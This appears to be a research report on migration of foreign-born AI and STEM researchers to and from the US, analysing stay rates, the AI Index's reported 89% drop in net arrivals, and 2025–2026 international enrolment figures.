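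The estimate depends directly on the assumed one-third drop. With a drop of one-tenth, it falls to between $72 billion and $145 billion. The one-third figure is based partly on surveys of 1,039 current students and postdocs and 611 prospective students, who answered hypothetical questions about policy changes. The survey of current students did not use a random sample. The paper also misstates the fall from 67% to 48% without optional practical training as 29 percentage points, when it is 19 points, or 28% of the starting level.

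A second route to one-third assumes that student numbers hold steady but the government ends optional practical training. About 48% of foreign STEM graduates now move on to a longer-term work visa, most of them after practical training. The scenario assumes that half of those who now go through practical training could find a sponsor without it. The share moving to a work visa would then fall to 31%, a relative drop of 35%. The assumption of half is a guess, and a different figure would change the result.

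The estimate also assumes that nobody replaces the missing graduates. The paper's evidence is that the number of foreign graduates in practical training grew sixfold between 2007 and 2019, with no lasting fall in H-1B workers arriving from abroad. Its argument is that if the two groups don't compete for visas, losing one won't bring in more of the other. The paper describes this evidence as indirect and "not definitive".

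The ten-year cost estimate is probably too high because it applies the full loss of growth from the first year. A workforce loss of 6.2% would take decades to build up, since people who graduated earlier would still be working.

None of these figures is specific to AI, though the proportional loss could be larger in computing. If 70% of foreign-born computer and mathematical scientists with doctorates trained in the US, as in STEM overall, then those US-trained scientists make up about 40% of all computer and mathematical scientists with doctorates. Losing a third of them would cut the total by about 13%.

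## Who stays and who arrives

The number of foreign AI researchers in the US could fall because graduates leave or because fewer people come. Data on departures are fairly good but stop in 2023. Data on arrivals run to autumn 2026, but few are specific to AI.

### How many doctorate recipients stay

NCSES estimates stay rates from its Survey of Doctorate Recipients. A stay rate is the percentage of people with temporary visas at the time they earned a US science or engineering doctorate who were living in the country on 1 February 2023. The short-term rate covers those who graduated in the academic years 2017 to 2019, about five years earlier, and the long-term rate covers those who graduated in 2012 to 2014. People who have since become citizens still count as having stayed, as do those who left and came back.

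Of the 44,450 people in the short-term group, 32,650 (73%) still lived in the US, according to NCSES's *Most U.S.-Trained Science and Engineering Doctorate Recipients on Temporary Visas Remain* (2025). The rates vary much more by nationality than between the technical fields, as NCSES's *U.S. stay rates for S&E doctorates holding temporary U.S. visas* (2026) shows:

| Group | Short-term stay rate | Long-term stay rate |
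|---|---|---|
| All science and engineering | 73% | 68% |
| Computer and mathematical sciences | 75% | 76% |
| Engineering | 80% | 71% |
| Citizens of China | 83% | 85% |
| Citizens of India | 86% | 75% |
| Citizens of Iran | 97% | 96% |
| Citizens of South Korea | 50% | 45% |

The two columns describe different people, so the table doesn't show anyone leaving or returning. The lower long-term rate for Indians could mean that some give up and leave after years of waiting for a green card, or that later graduates were more eager to stay.

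### The jump from 63% to 76%

The previous edition, NCSES's *Temporary visa holders receiving S&E doctorates in 2015–17 and 2010–12* (2024), measured residence in 2021. In computer and mathematical sciences, it reported a short-term stay rate of 79% and a long-term rate of 63%. In 2023, the short-term rate was four points lower and the long-term rate was 13 points higher.

That rise may not be a trend. The long-term groups are the classes of 2010 to 2012 and of 2012 to 2014, which share only one year. If the class of 2012 had the same stay rate in both surveys, the rate for the classes of 2013 and 2014 must have been about 20 points higher than for those of 2010 and 2011. Behaviour rarely changes that fast, and the long-term rate for all fields rose by only three points. NCSES also changed how it classifies fields and warns that field figures may not be comparable between years.

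Sampling error is another reason for caution. NCSES sampled 125,262 of roughly 1.22 million doctorate holders for the 2023 survey, and about 65% of people usually respond, according to *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). At those average rates, each long-term figure for computing is based on about 350 people, and the margin of error on the change is about 7 points. Chance could therefore explain the small fall in the short-term rate and some of the 13-point rise in the long-term rate, but probably not all of that rise.

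### What the stay rates leave out

People who have moved abroad are harder to survey, which could make stay rates look too high. Suppose 70 of 100 graduates live in the US and 65% of them reply, while only 45% of the 30 abroad do. An unadjusted count would give a stay rate of 77% instead of 70%. NCSES weights its results, which may correct some of this bias. But Shvadron and colleagues note that the NSF has advised against using some editions of the survey to study migration.

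They tracked US-trained scientists through their publications instead of using the survey. They matched dissertations to later papers and counted someone as having left after two consecutive years of mostly foreign addresses. When they checked this against researchers' own career records, 85% of the departures the rule flagged were real, and it caught about 80% of all departures.

Across the sciences and engineering, about 10% of all graduates, including Americans, had left the US after five years, 20% after ten and 25% after fifteen. Foreign nationals were a little over 40% of graduates. If everyone who left was a foreign national, about 77% of the foreign graduates were still in the US after five years, which is close to the NCSES figure. After ten years, only about 53% were, which is well below it. The true figures are somewhat higher, because some of those who left were Americans. The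 study also covers only people with at least five publications, so it misses many who took company jobs in the US and stopped publishing.

The same study used a language model to pick out AI dissertations. Between 20% and 30% of the graduates who wrote them left within 15 years, again counting all nationalities. NCSES doesn't publish a stay rate for AI.

The NCSES rates also cover only doctorates, while most foreign graduate students in computing are taking master's degrees. O'Brien (2024), writing for the think tank Economic Innovation Group, estimates that about three-quarters of international doctoral graduates stay in the US long-term, but only half of master's graduates and fewer than one in five bachelor's graduates do.

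### From graduates to workers

A stay rate of 75% reduces the foreign share of a graduating class only modestly. Suppose visa holders earn 60 of every 100 new doctorates, which is close to their actual share in computing. If 75% of them stay in the US and all the Americans do, 45 visa holders and 40 Americans remain, so the visa holders' share falls from 60% to 53%.

The result isn't very sensitive to the stay rate. At 90%, visa holders would be 57% of those who remain, and they would still be the majority unless their stay rate fell below two-thirds. At O'Brien's 50% for master's graduates, a class with the same starting mix would end up 43% visa holders. The foreign-born share would be higher in each case, since some of the 40 "Americans" are immigrants with green cards or citizenship.

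### Retention of AI researchers

The best AI-specific stay rates come from a CSET study with data only to about 2018. CSET collected career histories for 2,000 recent AI doctorate recipients from US universities. Around 90% of the international graduates took a job in the US after graduating, and more than 80% stayed for at least five years. The rate was above 90% for students from Taiwan, India, Iran and China, and around 75% for Europeans. Fewer than a fifth of those who left went to China.

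CSET found no sign that retention was falling, despite frequent reports that it was. Its five-year rate is slightly higher than the NCSES rate for computing, perhaps because AI graduates had better job offers than the mathematicians and statisticians in the same NCSES category.

Sheehan and Zhuang provide more recent evidence on only one group, the 100 researchers in MacroPolo's 2019 conference sample who had first degrees from China and worked at US institutions. By late 2025, 87 were still at US institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and 3 were at institutions elsewhere. If the 100 are a random sample of such researchers, the 95% interval for the share still at US institutions is roughly 79% to 92%. The 13% loss over six years is about 2.3% a year.

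This figure differs from an NCSES stay rate because some of the 100 were already established in 2019, and people who have stayed for years are probably less likely to leave than new graduates. Someone who moved to an American company's lab in Beijing would presumably still count among the 87.

A count of departures also doesn't measure how much each person contributes. One of the ten who went to China was Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, one of China's leading model developers. Five others became professors at top Chinese universities. In general, though, the best people don't seem more likely to leave. In Shvadron and colleagues' data, which cover all of science and engineering, graduates who stayed published slightly more early in their careers than those who left, and patents cited their papers about 10% more often. The researchers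 can't tell whether better scientists stay or whether being in the US helps scientists do better.

Sheehan and Zhuang think that the US has kept most of the Chinese researchers it had, but that more of the next generation are choosing to stay in China.

### The 89% fall in the AI Index

The most quoted figure on arrivals comes from the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The report states that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the US has dropped 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year.

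The 89% figure almost certainly describes net flow, meaning arrivals minus departures. The report's section on mobility measures only net flow, and Stanford HAI's web page *Research and Development* illustrates the 89% claim with a net-flow chart. But the headline refers to people "moving to the United States", and ThePrint's *India leads in AI talent, but also brain drain & anxiety* (2026) repeats the claim in those terms.

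Small changes in arrivals and departures can nearly wipe out a net flow. Suppose 1,000 researchers arrive in one year and 800 leave, for a net gain of 200. If arrivals then fall by 10% to 900 and departures rise by 10% to 880, the net gain falls by 90% to 20.

The absolute numbers are also small. Stanford HAI puts the US net flow at 26.0 in 2025, down from a peak of 324.6 in 2022, and labels the series a 12-month rolling average. The figures appear to be people per month, since every country's 2025 figure is a whole number divided by 12. If so, the US gained a net 312 people in 2025, compared with about 3,900 a year at the peak. The same dataset counts 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the US.

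### Moves the AI Index may miss

The data come from Zeki, a firm that identifies AI talent outside China from visible work such as papers, data repositories and new models. For 2025, the net flows of the 21 countries in the chart add up to a gain of four people, which is close to zero, as we would expect if Zeki counts only moves among those countries. In that case, the figures leave out everyone who moves to the US from China, the largest foreign source of conference authors, or returns there.

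They probably also miss many students, because someone who moves to the US for a doctorate and publishes their first paper there has no earlier work showing that they came from abroad.

Late records could make the latest drop look larger than it was. A researcher who changed jobs in mid-2025 may not publish under the new address until 2026, so recent arrivals and departures may both be missing, which would shrink the recorded net flow. If Zeki recorded only half of the true net flow for 2025, the real figure would be 52 a month, and the one-year fall would be 60% instead of 80%.

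Other countries' flows were also close to zero in 2025, and India's large net outflow had shrunk to 17 a month. Late records could explain this, but so could fewer Indians moving to the US. Revised 2025 figures in a later edition would help settle the question.

### When the fall happened

About half of the 89% drop that ThePrint reports happened in the last year, though its phrase "an 80 per cent decline in the last year alone" could easily suggest that most of it did. If the 2017 level is 100, an 89% fall leaves 11. The level a year earlier must have been 55, since 11 is 80% lower than 55. The flow therefore fell by 45 points between 2017 and 2024 and by 44 points in the last year.

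If both percentages refer to the published net-flow series, the monthly figure rose from about 236 in 2017 to a peak of about 325 in 2022, fell by 195 to about 130 in 2024, and fell by another 104 in 2025. Nearly two-thirds of the drop since the peak came before 2025, so that year's policy changes can't explain most of it. Stanford HAI calls the decline "accelerating", which is true in percentage terms, but the yearly drop in the monthly figure hardly changed.

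### Enrolment in 2025 and 2026

University enrolment is a better guide to how many students are arriving. The Institute of International Education (IIE) surveys universities each autumn and publishes a fuller count a year later. The table combines IIE's *Four Things To Know About the Fall 2025 Snapshot* (2025), the full count in IIE's *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students* (2026), and the latest snapshot, as reported in Alonso's *International Student Enrollment Down 9% in Fall 2026* (2026). Each figure is the change from the year before.

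| Group | Fall 2025 snapshot | Full count, 2025/26 | Fall 2026 snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| New international students | −17% | −18% | −15% |
| All international graduate students | −12% | −13% | −15% |
| Graduates in optional practical training | +14% | +14% | −6% |
| Total | −1% | −3% | −9% |

The 2025 snapshot was close to the full count, which is some reason to trust the 2026 one. Together, the figures suggest that from fall 2024 to fall 2026, new international enrolment fell by about 30% and the number of international graduate students fell by about 26%.

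The split between master's and doctoral students matters for AI research. In 2025/26, the number of international master's students fell by 22% while the number of doctoral students rose by 3%. The doctoral figure includes students who started years ago, so it could rise even if fewer new students came. The Council of Graduate Schools' *Status of International Graduate Students in the United States* (2026) reports that, in a survey for fall 2026, applications and offers fell for both master's and doctoral programs, with larger drops for master's.

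Students from India accounted for nearly all of the fall in international graduate enrolment in 2025/26. IIE counted 116,609 Indian graduate students, down by about 60,000, or 34%. The total from all countries fell by about 63,000. Chinese graduate enrolment fell by only 5%.

IIE also counted 286,168 international students in mathematics and computer science in 2025/26, more than in any other field. That total covers all levels of study, and one year's figure isn't enough to tell how much the field has shrunk. Computing may have shrunk more than the average field if it relied heavily on Indian master's students.

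Universities mostly blame government policy. *Fewer students are traveling from abroad to study at US universities* (Hollingsworth, 2026) reports that, of the more than 800 universities in the 2026 snapshot, 88% cited the visa application process and 70% cited travel restrictions. Alonso reports that 45% also cited costs. These are administrators' opinions, not students' own reasons.

Two further rules could affect who stays. The Department of Homeland Security has proposed charging universities $70,000 for each student who takes optional practical training. It has also finalised a rule that would require students to get federal approval to stay longer than four years. A judge has temporarily blocked that rule, which would affect many doctoral students. Any effects on the class of 2026 won't appear in NCSES's short-term stay rate until about 2031 if NCSES keeps its present method.

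### Why the foreign-born share changes slowly

Even a lasting fall in arrivals lowers the foreign-born share slowly, because most foreign-born researchers arrived years ago. Suppose again that a field has 1,000 researchers, 600 of them foreign-born. Each year 5% of each group leaves, and 30 foreign-born and 20 US-born researchers join. If foreign-born arrivals fall permanently by 30%, from 30 to 21 a year, the foreign-born share drops from 60% to 58% after five years and 57% after ten, and eventually settles at 51%.

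The share falls faster in a field with more turnover. If 20% of each group left each year, and 120 foreign-born and 80 US-born people normally replaced them, the same 30% cut would lower the share to about 54% in five years. Conference samples may therefore show a decline sooner than workforce surveys, because many authors are students, who are replaced every few years.
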